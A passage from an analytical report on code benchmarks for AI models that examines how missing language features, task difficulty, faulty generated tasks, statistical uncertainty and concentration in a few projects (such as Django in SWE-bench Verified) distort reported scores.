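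Rewriting HumanEval's reference solutions to use fewer operators, without changing the prompts or tests, would bring the feature shares closer to those of real projects but wouldn't change any model's score. So the surplus of operators can't inflate a score by itself. Any inflation must come from the kinds of task the benchmark lacks, such as adding a method to an existing class or recovering from a failed network connection.

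The shares of feature uses therefore can't replace wᵢ and tᵢ in the formula. Object-Oriented Programming accounts for about 8% of feature uses in the 30 real projects. If all programming tasks were the same length, the share that needed it could be anywhere from about 8%, if those tasks used no other feature, to 100%, if every task used it a little. HumanEval's total variation distance of 0.24 from the projects doesn't limit the error in its scores, because that distance is calculated from shares of feature uses and the limit requires shares of tasks.

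### Tasks that use several features

The formula also works only if the groups don't overlap, and groups based on language features do overlap. A function that reads a file may contain a loop, a `with` statement and a `try` block. If it is counted once in each group, the group sizes add up to more than the size of the benchmark.

Overlap also makes a model's score on one feature depend on what else is in the benchmark. The next table shows an imaginary model's scores on two benchmarks. Each benchmark has 100 tasks, 25 of which need a class.

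| What the task needs | Model's pass rate | Tasks in benchmark 1 | Tasks in benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither classes nor exception handling | 0.90 | 70 | 70 |
| A class only | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| Exception handling only | 0.60 | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 0.40 | 5 | 20 |

The model passes 72% of the class tasks in benchmark 1 and 48% of those in benchmark 2. Its abilities are the same, but most of the class tasks in benchmark 2 also need exception handling, which it is weak at. Reporting that the model "scores 48% on classes" would therefore be accurate but misleading.

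A failed task doesn't show which feature caused the failure. The model may have written a correct class but made a mistake in a loop condition. The new tasks by Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues have this problem too, since each centres on a single KU but also uses variables, conditions and other common features.

The cleanest solution is to make a separate group for each combination of features, as in the table. This works for two or three features, but 20 KUs have over a million possible combinations, and HumanEval has only 164 tasks. A cruder alternative is to assign each task to the rarest feature it needs, under a rule fixed in advance. The groups then don't overlap, but a low score for the database group may still be due to something other than databases.

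A regression can estimate how much each feature changes the chance of success while holding the others constant. It needs tasks both with and without each feature, so it can't estimate the effect of operators when almost every task has them. It also can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together, such as File Handling and Context Managers in a benchmark where every file is opened in a `with` statement.

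### Bounds for work the benchmark doesn't test

If a benchmark has no tasks in some group, the model has no pass rate there, and the formula can't give a single answer. It can still give a range. Let u be the share of the target mix that needs untested features, and s the model's score on the rest. The model might fail all of the untested work or pass all of it, so

(1 − u)s ≤ true score ≤ (1 − u)s + u

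If a model scores s = 0.9 on the tested part of the target mix and a share u = 0.25 of the mix is untested, its true score lies between 0.675 and 0.925. The upper end is above 0.9 because the model could be better at the untested work than at the tested work. These bounds hold only if s is calculated with the tested tasks in the same proportions as in the target mix, so the benchmark score may need reweighting first.

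The range is always u wide. Adding more tasks of the kinds already in the benchmark makes s more precise but doesn't narrow the range, whereas adding even a few tasks with the missing features would. Even on a saturated benchmark, a model that scores 0.99 could still have a true score anywhere from 0.74 to 0.99 if a quarter of the target work is untested.

A stated assumption can also narrow the range. If we assume the model is no better on untested work than on tested work, the upper end falls to s, which is 0.9 in the example. If we also assume it passes at least half of the untested work, the lower end rises to 0.8.

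The bounds are wider when comparing two models, because the untested work might favour either one. Suppose the models score 0.9 and 0.8 on the tested part, and again u = 0.25. The tested work gives the first model an overall lead of 0.075, but the untested work could change that by up to 0.25 in either direction. Without further assumptions, a ten-point lead on the tested part settles the order only if less than about 9% of the target work is untested.

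The value of u for HumanEval is unknown. Its ten missing KUs account for about 13% of feature uses in the real projects, but the proportion of real tasks that need at least one of them is probably higher, because a task counts if it needs even one class or file operation.

A benchmark can also leave some levels of difficulty untested. Sun and colleagues found that HumanEval has no tasks in a stretch covering 16.5% of its difficulty range. A model could improve a lot within that stretch, and its score might not change. The largest gap in MBPP+, which has 378 tasks, is only 4.9%.

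### Averages over tasks and over groups

The usual score is an average over all tasks (the *micro-average*), so larger groups of tasks count for more. The *macro-average* is the average of the groups' pass rates, which gives every group the same weight. If a model passes 90% of 90 basic tasks and 50% of 10 class-based tasks, its micro-average is 0.86 and its macro-average is 0.70.

The group average weights every group equally, which matches the target mix only if the groups are equally common there, so it isn't automatically the fairer of the two. Sun and colleagues do prove that equal weighting is the safest choice when two models have a certain average gap but nobody knows at which levels of difficulty it arises. An even spread across those levels is then the only mix that preserves the gap in the worst case.

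Equal weighting of the 20 KUs would ignore what people already know about language features. Like counting the missing KUs, it would also treat rare and common KUs alike, and the result would depend on how broad each KU is.

Averaging over categories instead of tasks may make little difference to a ranking. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for AI models of DNA, has 100 tasks in 13 categories, the largest of which has 30 tasks. Its main score averages over categories. Switching to an average over tasks changed the scores of 40 models by 0.009 on average, on a measure with a maximum of 1, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. The choice might matter more in a code benchmark with a few class-based tasks if models varied more in how well they handled them. Reporting both averages is an easy check, and a large gap between them shows that the model's pass rate varies with the kind of task.

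### How uncertain a feature's score is

A score on one feature rests on only a few tasks, so luck matters more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. If each of n independent tasks is a simple pass or fail, the standard error of a score s is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. A score of 85% on HumanEval's 164 tasks has a standard error of 2.8 points. If eight of those tasks use a certain feature and the model passes six, its score on the feature is 75% with a standard error of 15 points, and the interval runs from 45% to an impossible 105%.

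Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual interval is also too narrow for small samples. In their simulations with 100 tasks, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model passes every task, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The paper recommends the *Wilson interval*, which stays between 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian interval. The next table gives Wilson intervals for a model that passes 75% of its tasks.

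| Tasks with the feature | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 8 | 41% to 93% |
| 40 | 60% to 86% |
| 164 | 68% to 81% |
| 1,000 | 72% to 78% |

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues had an average of 40 new tasks per KU, so gaps of a few points between models on one KU mean little. HumanEval has at most two tasks with exception handling. Even with two, a model that passes both has a Wilson interval of 34% to 100% for its pass rate on such tasks.

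Small groups also make an average over groups less precise. In the earlier example with 90 basic and 10 class-based tasks, the standard error is 3.3 points for the average over tasks and 8.1 points for the average over groups, because the ten class-based tasks count for half of the group average. Any reweighting that gives a few tasks a lot of weight makes the score less precise in the same way.

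These calculations assume that tasks are independent, and related tasks aren't. A model that knows Django well, for example, will tend to do well on many of SWE-bench's tasks. Miller's remedy is the *clustered standard error*, which adds a term for every pair of tasks in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different tasks from the same cluster, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. If a model tends to pass or fail related tasks together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one.

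Suppose 40 class-based coding tasks come from eight projects, five from each, and results from the same project have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average score triples, so the 40 tasks are only as informative as about 13 independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the clustered formula also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data, so eight projects would be too few to rely on it.

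Generating more answers to each task reduces a score's variance only to a limit. Miller gives an example where pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A second answer per task cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited answers can't cut it by more than two-thirds. In that case, ten answers to each of 40 tasks, 400 answers in all, would give about the same variance as one answer to each of 100 tasks.

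Comparing two models on the same tasks is more efficient, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. Miller recommends calculating the standard error from the difference between the models on each task. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that does this and handles clusters. In Miller's example, the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and there is no random variation between answers. Detecting a true difference of three points with 80% probability then takes about 970 tasks. By the same formula, 40 tasks are enough only for a difference of about 15 points, and eight tasks for one of about 33. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports a similar limit from real results. With ten questions from a set of reasoning tests, all but one of the methods for choosing the questions needed a gap of almost 15 points to rank two models reliably.

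Testing many features makes false alarms likely. If a researcher compares two models that are equally good at everything on 20 features, using the usual 5% threshold and independent tests, the chance of at least one "significant" difference is 64%. A researcher who finds a weakness on one feature out of 20 therefore needs a second set of tasks to confirm it.

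## Experiments that added or balanced missing features

Two studies tested AI models on newly written tasks that need the features missing from HumanEval and MBPP, to see whether those benchmarks inflate scores. In both studies, the models did much worse on the new tasks. But the new tasks were also harder than the old ones, and some appear to be faulty, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from the features.

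### How GPT-4o-mini wrote 440 tasks

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues wanted tasks for the ten knowledge units (KUs) that both benchmarks lack and for Exception Handling, which is nearly absent from both. For each KU, they ranked the files in their 30 real projects by how often each file used that KU. They then gave GPT-4o-mini one file at a time, starting with the top-ranked file, and asked it to write a task based on that file.

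The prompt required a task of medium to hard difficulty that needed the KU and drew on at most three functions from the file. The task could use only basic data types, so that it could run without the rest of the project. It also had to list at least six to eight sub-goals, each precise enough that there was only one correct way to do it. The model had to supply a solution and at least five tests in the same response.

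Each task then went through four automatic checks. GPT-4o judged whether the solution fit the description, and the KU detector had to find the KU in the solution. The solution also had to run without errors and pass its own tests. If a task failed a check, GPT-4o-mini tried again, up to five times, before moving on to the next file.

The researchers added five tasks per KU at a time until a Wilcoxon test no longer found a significant difference between the KU shares of the enlarged benchmark and those of the projects. This produced 440 tasks, an average of 40 per KU. The original benchmarks would already have passed this test based on their published shares, so it isn't clear why the researchers kept adding tasks for so long. Two of the researchers then reviewed 110 of the tasks together and found that every description was meaningful and matched its KU.

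Adding the 440 tasks reduced the Jensen-Shannon distance between HumanEval and the projects from 0.335 to 0.118, and between MBPP and the projects from 0.319 to 0.122. Object-Oriented Programming's share of the enlarged HumanEval was 8.3%, almost the same as in the projects. About two-thirds of the remaining divergence comes from Data Structure, Function and String Manipulation, for which the researchers wrote no tasks.

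### What happened to the scores

The researchers tested seven models, the newest from early 2025. The next table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, on the new tasks, and on both together. The last column is recalculated to count each of the 604 tasks once.

| Model | HumanEval | New tasks | Together, as published | Together, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
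| Gemma3 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Granite3 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| StarCoder2 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

Every model's score fell. The published drops across pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5 range from 12.5% to 44.8% of the original score. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues took this as evidence that the original mix of KUs had inflated the scores.

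The published totals give HumanEval a weight of about 39%, although it supplies only 27% of the 604 tasks. That weight would be right for about 260 new tasks instead of 440, and the totals for MBPP imply about 280. The paper also reports two different sets of scores for what should be the same new tasks. Gemma3, for example, has a pass@1 of 0.59 in the comparison with HumanEval and 0.53 in the one with MBPP. Perhaps the researchers scored only some of the 440 tasks each time, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. With each task counted once, the drops in pass@1 would be 19% to 55% instead of 16% to 45%.

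The size of the drop also depends on how many tasks are added relative to the size of the original benchmark. The same 440 tasks lowered scores on MBPP by only 4% to 16%, mainly because MBPP is six times as large as HumanEval. GPT-4o-mini's combined score on HumanEval would have been 0.80 with 44 new tasks and 0.48 with 4,400. The gap between its 0.89 on the old tasks and 0.46 on the new ones is therefore more informative than any combined score.

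### Missing features or harder tasks?

That gap could have several causes, because the new tasks differ from HumanEval in more than their features, most obviously in difficulty. HumanEval's tasks are mostly easy, while the prompt for the new tasks specified medium to hard ones with at least six sub-goals, and a program usually fails if it gets any sub-goal wrong. If a model got each sub-goal right 90% of the time, whatever the feature, it would pass 90% of tasks with one sub-goal and 0.9⁷, or 48%, of tasks with seven. GPT-4o-mini's scores of 0.89 and 0.46 are close to those rates, so the gap could be this large even if the model had no particular weakness with classes or exception handling.

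Another possible cause is that the models saw HumanEval solutions in training. HumanEval has been public since 2021, whereas the new tasks were unpublished when these models were trained.

The study could have separated these causes by using the same prompt to write control tasks for common KUs, such as Loop and Condition. The gap would then have split into two parts:

HumanEval score − new score = (HumanEval score − control score) + (control score − new score)

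The first part is the effect of harder and less familiar tasks, and the second is the effect of the features. For example, if GPT-4o-mini had scored 0.60 on the control tasks, 29 points of the 43-point gap would have come from the harder, less familiar tasks and 14 from the features. There were no control tasks, so the features could account for anywhere from none to all of the gap.

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that some uses of a KU are harder than others, and leave the effect of difficulty to future work. Their statistical test confirms that scores are lower on the enlarged benchmarks, but it can't show why.

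### Common features had the lowest scores

Comparing the scores for individual KUs is fairer, because the same model wrote all the new tasks from the same prompt. The next table shows the average pass@1 of the seven models.

| Knowledge unit | Share in real projects | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Object-Oriented Programming | 8.17% | 0.32 |
| Exception Handling | 4.02% | 0.17 |
| Networking | 1.26% | 0.25 |
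| File Handling | 0.89% | 0.18 |
| Decorators | 0.75% | 0.55 |
| Database | 0.43% | 0.35 |
| Concurrency | 0.41% | 0.42 |
| Serialization | 0.34% | 0.58 |
| Context Managers | 0.25% | 0.33 |
| Generators | 0.14% | 0.70 |
| Closures | 0.05% | 0.61 |

The rank correlation between a KU's share in real projects and its average score is −0.81, so the more common KUs tended to have lower scores. This is evidence against the idea that models fail on these KUs because the features are rare, though it doesn't show that being common makes a feature hard.

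Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues suggest that models struggle with these KUs because current benchmarks give them little attention. But HumanEval and MBPP lack closures and generators as completely as they lack classes and file handling, so something else must explain why the averages range from 0.17 to 0.70.

One possibility is that some kinds of task are harder to specify. A task about generators can ask for a sequence of numbers with a clear right answer. A task about exception handling has to state exactly what the program should do after each kind of error, or a model that makes a different reasonable choice will fail the tests.

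### Signs of faulty tasks

Five of the seven models score exactly 0.82 on Generators, including Mixtral, which scores no higher than 0.44 on any other KU. If there were 40 generator tasks, 0.82 would mean 33 were solved. The most likely explanation is that 33 tasks were easy enough for all five models, and the other seven had descriptions or tests that no reasonable answer could satisfy. This is an inference from the scores, and confirming it would require examining the tasks.

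GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.00 on Generators, Closures, Exception Handling and Networking but 0.71 on Decorators, the best of any model. A custom decorator is normally a closure, so a model that can write decorators should also be able to write closures. The zeros probably come from a problem with the format of its answers or with the way the researchers ran them. GPT-3.5-Turbo also has the largest drop of the seven models, so the upper end of the published range, 44.8%, may be partly an artefact.

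GPT-4o-mini wrote all 440 tasks, each with a solution that passes all the tests. Yet when it was given only the descriptions, it solved 46% of the tasks on the first attempt and 55% within five attempts. It had already written working code with these features, so many of the descriptions may have left out something that the tests required.

The paper prints three of the new tasks, and all three have mismatches.

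- The concurrency task asks for the sum of a list of doubled numbers, but the function's first line promises a list. The test expects the number 12, so a model that followed the first line would fail.
- The object-oriented task asks for a list of products with valid discounts. The test expects the text "ProductB: 150", a format that the description never specifies.
- The exception-handling task asks the program to log how many valid numbers it found. The reference solution instead prints a message for each piece of text. The test printed with it belongs to the object-oriented task, presumably because of a copying error in the paper.

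The automatic checks couldn't catch the first two problems because they showed only that the solution agreed with the tests, which is expected when the same model writes both in one response. A better check would be to give each task's description to several stronger models and read every task that none of them could solve.

Faulty tasks could explain much of the gap. Based on the scores for the Generators KU, 18% of its tasks may have been impossible to pass. If the same were true of all the new tasks, GPT-4o-mini's score of 0.46 would rise to 0.56 when only valid tasks are counted.

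Older benchmarks have similar problems. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) manually inspected 114 of the tasks that leading models were most likely to fail in four popular code benchmarks. They found four recurring weaknesses in the models, but also complications in the tasks that often led to failure.

### PythonSaga

*PythonSaga* took a different approach to the same question two years earlier. It lists 38 programming concepts from three coding practice sites. Some are language features, such as error handling and context managers, but many are algorithms or data structures, such as dynamic programming, heaps and graphs.

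Five postgraduate students with at least three years of Python experience labelled all 164 HumanEval tasks and a random 164 from MBPP. For each task, they chose the one concept that mattered most for solving it and rated the task easy, medium or hard. A task that needed both a loop and a dictionary therefore counted towards only one of them.

Five basic concepts, including mathematics and control flow, accounted for 72% of the HumanEval tasks and 77% of the MBPP tasks. Fourteen concepts never appeared, among them object-oriented programming, trees and graphs. Five students rated the difficulty of each task. By majority vote, 85% of the HumanEval tasks were easy and 0.6% were hard, while 90% of the MBPP tasks were easy and none were hard. At least four of the five students agreed on 68% of the HumanEval tasks and 82% of the MBPP tasks.

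The PythonSaga team then wrote a benchmark with one easy, two medium and two hard tasks per concept. Five tasks for each of the 38 concepts would make 190, but the benchmark has 185, so one concept is probably missing. The team took the problems from coding practice sites and rewrote them by hand as everyday stories. For example, finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated letter became finding the longest stretch of cars at a show without a repeated brand.

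Models did badly on these tasks. GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 12.4%, GPT-3.5 had 7.2%, and the best of the 14 open models, a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama, had 4.1%. With ten attempts per task, GPT-4 reached 33.1%.

These scores are far below the same models' scores on HumanEval, but the new benchmark changed the difficulty as well as the concepts. The share of easy tasks fell from 85% to 20%. The team also rewrote the problems, partly to make them harder to recognise, which adds a challenge unrelated to the concepts or the share of easy tasks.

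The results by concept suggest that the missing concepts weren't the main problem. GPT-4 solved 42% of the tasks on basic concepts at least once in 20 attempts, slightly less than the 47% it solved on intermediate ones. No model solved any of the tasks on basic data structures, such as lists and dictionaries, which are among the five most common concepts in HumanEval and MBPP. Because the old benchmarks cover these structures well, something else about the tasks must have caused the failures.

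The instructions may be part of the cause. A sample task from the benchmark defines a function that receives the number of toys as an argument, but also includes the instruction to "take input from the user" for that number. A program that followed this instruction would wait for someone to type and would probably fail the tests. The car-show task also calls for user input and a printed answer, although the tasks are supposed to be functions like those in HumanEval.

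Even without these problems, the balanced benchmark wouldn't represent real code. It gives maximum-flow algorithms, which most programmers never write, the same weight as functions. A low score on it shows that a model can't do many of these tasks, but it doesn't show that the model's HumanEval score overstates how well it would do at ordinary programming.

### Rare in the training data

The gap Zhou and colleagues found between common and rare labels probably reflects a shortage of training examples for the rare ones. For each of three tasks, they split the test data into a half with common labels and a half with rare ones. One task was to suggest the next Java library calls in a program. In its data, 213 of the 99,317 different calls made up half of all uses.

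The largest difference was for CodeBERT, an early code model, on revising code after a reviewer's comment. It produced exactly the right revision 17.7% of the time on the common half and 5.0% on the rare half. The paper gives this difference as 254%, relative to the rare-half score, but it would usually be stated as a 72% drop from the common-half score.

In one of their examples, a model had to suggest three library calls in order. It got the first two right. The third should have been `String.copyValueOf`, which had only 47 examples in the dataset, but the model suggested another way of creating a string, which had 5,046.

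These were small models that other researchers or the team had trained on each dataset, so a rare label had few training examples. Today's models train on far more code. Generators make up a tiny share of Python code, but billions of lines still contain many of them, which may be why models did well on the generator tasks. A shortage of training examples is more likely to matter for obscure libraries and rarely used languages.

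*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested this for whole languages by running four models on versions of HumanEval, MBPP and other benchmarks in several programming languages. The models did well in Python and Java. In Gleam and MoonBit, two new languages with very little public code, pass@1 ranged from 0% to 20% and averaged 9%. The tasks were the same in each language, so their difficulty can't explain the gap. This is much better evidence that a lack of training data lowers scores than either of the experiments with new tasks, but it concerns entire languages rather than features of a well-known one.

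### Gaps between kinds of software

Scores also differ between areas of programming. *DOMAINEVAL* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, including GPT-4o-mini, on 2,454 tasks built from functions in popular GitHub projects and sorted by project type.

| Area | Average pass@1 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 82.4% | 90.4% |
| Networking | 61.6% | 70.3% |
| Basic operations | 59.3% | 69.2% |
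| Visualisation | 46.7% | 59.7% |
| System | 37.5% | 51.0% |
| Cryptography | 33.1% | 43.0% |

The comparison is better controlled than the two experiments above, because all the tasks came from real code through the same automatic process. Length doesn't explain the gap, because the computation tasks had the best scores even though their reference code was the longest. It averages 63 lines, including the code around the function, compared with 34 to 42 lines in the other areas.

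The mix of areas has a large effect on the overall score. Computation supplies 1,705 of the tasks, or 69%. Zhu and colleagues averaged the scores for the six areas, which gives GPT-4o-mini 63.9%. Weighting every task equally would give it 81.5%. GPT-4o-mini would stay in first place under any mix, though, because it has the best score, or ties for it, in all six areas.

These gaps concern knowledge of a subject more than language features. In one cryptography task, GPT-4o-mini had to take the square root of a very large whole number. It used Python's ordinary power operator, which fails on numbers that large, instead of a function made for whole numbers. In a system task, the models had to read the output of a Linux command that reports memory use. None of the 12 models passed, and one common mistake was code that ignored how the output's wording changes with the computer's language settings.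 HumanEval already contains a lot of arithmetic and text processing, so a count of language features would show nothing unusual about either failure.

### A fairer test

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the KU experiment on the leading models of 2026. Running the 440 tasks on newer models would show whether the scores have risen, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the features from the effect of task difficulty.

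The most direct way to do that is to write pairs of tasks that differ only in the feature they need. The next example shows reference solutions for one such pair. Both add up the numbers in a list of lines and skip any line that isn't a number, using a supplied function called `parse`.

```python
# Version 1: parse returns None for a bad line
def total(lines, parse):
    result = 0
    for line in lines:
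        value = parse(line)
        if value is not None:
            result += value
    return result

# Version 2: parse raises ValueError for a bad line
def total(lines, parse):
    result = 0
    for line in lines:
        try:
            result += parse(line)
        except ValueError:
            pass
    return result
```

The two descriptions would differ only in the sentence about what `parse` does with a bad line. The tests would use the same lines and expect the same totals. Only the second version needs exception handling. To confirm this, one can run the first solution on the second version's tests, where it should crash.

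Similar pairs of task versions are possible for other features. For classes, one version could store a bank balance in a dictionary and the other in a class with the same operations. For generators, one version could return a list of running totals and the other could produce them one at a time from an endless input, where returning a complete list is impossible.

A model's average difference in pass rate between the two versions then estimates the feature's effect. This takes more tasks than the KU study had. If a model passes only one version in 20% of pairs, detecting a true difference of ten percentage points with 80% probability takes about 155 pairs for that feature, with one attempt at each task. The tasks also have to be hard enough for the model to fail some, because a difference can't show up if both scores are close to 100%. The strongest current models would pass nearly every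 pair as simple as the one above.

Some recent benchmarks already use parts of this approach. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang et al., 2026) uses the same 58 projects for tasks of four sizes, from single functions to whole repositories, so that differences between projects would not distort the comparison between sizes. *CodeEval* (2026) labels its tasks by complexity, type of problem and programming concept. With enough tasks for each combination of labels, one could compare two concepts at the same complexity.

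Where matched pairs aren't practical, a regression can adjust for some of the differences. *DevBench* (2026) used several AI models to write its tasks, then tested whether models did better on tasks written by their own family. Its regression predicted whether a model would pass each task based on the model tested, the family of the model that wrote the task, the programming language, the task category and the length of the missing code. A regression on language features could include similar controls, but it can adjust only for measured differences, and solution length is a crude measure of difficulty.

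Matched pairs test only whether the feature itself causes failures. In real projects, code with concurrency or database access may also be harder for other reasons, such as depending on more of the surrounding program, and matching removes those differences by design. A model could therefore do equally well on both versions of every pair and still do worse on real database work than its HumanEval score suggests.

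## Whether benchmarks built from real projects have a realistic mix

Taking tasks from real projects doesn't guarantee a realistic mix, because benchmark builders can use only a small part of what the projects contain. A task needs a clear description and tests that run, and much real code lacks one or the other. SWE-bench, for example, kept only about one in 40 of the pull requests its builders collected. Its mix of language features therefore depends on which projects they chose and which changes passed their filters.

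### Benchmarks that match 500 repositories

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) designed *DevEval* to match the proportions found in real projects. They examined over a million functions in 500 popular Python packages, 50 from each of ten subject areas. Only 27% were *standalone*, meaning that they used nothing beyond Python and public libraries. The rest depended on classes, functions or variables defined elsewhere in the same project. Every function in HumanEval and MBPP is standalone.

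The team then looked for functions to use as tasks. Of 590,365 candidates, only 3,764 had runnable tests. Thirteen developers wrote descriptions and discarded unsuitable code, which left 2,846. The team picked 1,874 of these that together matched the 500 repositories. *EvoCodeBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same repositories as the model for a smaller benchmark of 275 functions from 25 newer projects.

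| | HumanEval | DevEval | EvoCodeBench | 500 repositories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone functions | 100% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Average number of dependencies | 0 | 3.41 | 3.46 | 3.22 |

The averages apparently leave out standalone functions, since DevEval's 4,672 dependencies average only 2.5 across all 1,874 of its functions. DevEval also roughly matches the 500 repositories in where its dependencies are located. For example, 30% are in other files in both.

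By these measures, the two benchmarks are almost identical. Yet GPT-4 solved 53.0% of the tasks in DevEval and only 20.7% of those in EvoCodeBench, even though it saw the code around the missing function in both cases. The number of dependencies can't explain the 32-point gap. EvoCodeBench uses projects created after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Its task descriptions also came from a language model, whereas developers wrote DevEval's.

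Dependencies affect scores. When GPT-4 had to work without the surrounding code, it solved 17.4% of DevEval and 7.3% of EvoCodeBench. But a benchmark can have a realistic share of functions with dependencies and still have an unrealistic mix of language features. Suppose two functions each call one helper in the same file, but one also loops over a list, while the other opens a network connection and handles three kinds of error. Both count as functions with one dependency.

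Neither team chose functions by their language features, so only a count of those features would show whether their mix is realistic. The need for working tests probably makes some features rarer than in real projects, because code that contacts a server or a database is harder to test automatically than code that transforms a list.

The share of standalone functions also depends on project size. In *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), models must write 61 entire Python projects from written requirements and design diagrams. In projects with fewer than 500 lines, 70.6% of the functions and methods were standalone, compared with 26.2% in those with 2,000 lines or more. The published overall figure, 44.7%, is the unweighted average of four size groups. Weighting the groups by how many functions they contain gives about 38%.

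RealBench's largest projects average about 2,400 lines, so most of its tasks resemble small tools rather than the large packages in the DevEval comparison. Both kinds of project are real, so a builder who aims for 27% standalone functions has already chosen to represent large, popular packages.

### One project can supply half of the tasks

Django supplies 231 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 46%, according to the counts in *SWE-ABS* (2026). The mathematics library SymPy supplies another 75 and the documentation tool Sphinx 44, so three projects account for 70% of the benchmark. Flask, a popular web framework, has one task. Django's share of the full SWE-bench was 37%, so the screening that removed flawed tasks also made the benchmark less balanced.

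If a model's solve rate on Django rises by ten percentage points, its overall score rises by 4.6 points. The one Flask task can change the score by only 0.2 points. The main SWE-bench leaderboard gives each entry a single percentage, which doesn't show whether a model is good at Python projects in general or mostly at Django. Solve rates for each project would show this, but those for the smallest projects would be very uncertain.

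*SWE-ABS* tried to strengthen the tests for each task, and succeeded for 28% of the scikit-learn tasks, 44% of the Django tasks and 82% of the Astropy tasks. Tests with more room for improvement may also accept more wrong answers. If so, the mix of projects could distort a score even for a model that is equally good at all the projects.

The tasks also tend to be short. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) gives the estimated time a programmer would need to fix each issue in SWE-bench Verified. The estimate was under 15 minutes for 194 of the 500 issues and over four hours for only three.

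Even for someone who works on Django, SWE-bench Verified covers only some of the work. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) argues that developers need more varied tests before claiming that tuning a model for one benchmark has made it better at coding. Its case study uses Django because the project makes up a large share of SWE-bench Verified. One of its tests gives a model the first half of a Django method and asks for the rest, which is a different task from fixing a reported bug.

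Newer benchmarks for AI agents have similar concentrations. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests whether a search tool can find the files an agent needs to read before it changes a project. The 345 tasks with a correct answer come from 25 projects, but one of them, the Go web framework Gin, supplies 88. Thirteen of the projects are mainly in Python and only three in Go, so counting projects by language would understate Go's share of the tasks.

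This concentration changes the results. The next table shows what share of the needed files each tool placed among its first 20 suggestions.

| Search tool | Every task counts equally | Every project counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| RepoMap | 63.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.1% | 63.4% |

When every project counts equally, Qwen3-4B moves from third place to first, and RepoMap, which ranks files by how they refer to one another, falls from second to sixth out of eight. Equal weighting is less precise, because 21 of the projects have only 142 tasks between them, or about seven each. Still, RepoMap's 17-point drop suggests that much of its success came from a few projects.

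Using more projects keeps any one of them from dominating a benchmark, but it doesn't balance the languages. *VibeMemBench* (2026), which tests whether agents benefit from a memory of earlier work, has 111 tasks from 90 projects in nine languages. According to the paper, the overall score mainly reflects Python and three other mainstream languages. The next table adds three benchmarks, using the composition listed in *MemTrace* (2026).

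| Benchmark | Tasks | Projects | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 | 46% from Django |
| Agent Retrieval Bench | 345 | 25 | 26% from Gin |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 | 7 | 23% from go-zero |
| SWE-EVO | 48 | 7 | All Python |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 91 | 91% in Python, TypeScript or Go |

DeepSWE has 34 or 35 tasks in each of its three main languages, but none in Java. This even split makes languages easier to compare, but it would match the mix of languages in a team's work only by chance. The multilingual version of SWE-bench has 300 tasks across nine languages, an average of 33 per language, which is too few to give a precise score for any one language.

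VibeMemBench also shows how a benchmark's purpose can determine its mix of tasks. It includes a task only if a record of earlier work helped one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, solve it more often. That rule makes sense for studying memory, but it excludes every task that the model always solved without help.

### The same label can mean different work

Benchmarks described as testing the same kind of work can contain very different code changes. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) compared 2,487 Python tasks from five benchmarks.

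| Benchmark | Tasks | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Resolves a reported issue |
| SWE-Gym Lite | 230 | Resolves a reported issue, in other projects |
| FEA-Bench | 1,401 | Adds new functions or classes |
| FeatBench | 156 | Changes existing functions without adding or deleting any |
| FeatureBench | 200 | Restores at least 100 lines that the builders removed |

The last three all describe their tasks as implementing features. To compare the changes themselves, the researchers measured each reference solution in three ways.

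*Spread* is how widely a change is distributed. One measure is the share of the project's directories that the change reaches. Another is how evenly it is divided among files. If a change touches n files and a fraction pₖ of the changed lines is in file k, the evenness is

H = −(1 / log₂ n) Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The measure is 1 when every file has the same number of changed lines. When the changed lines are split 90/10 between two files, it is 0.47. It is 0 by definition when only one file changes, as in 429 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

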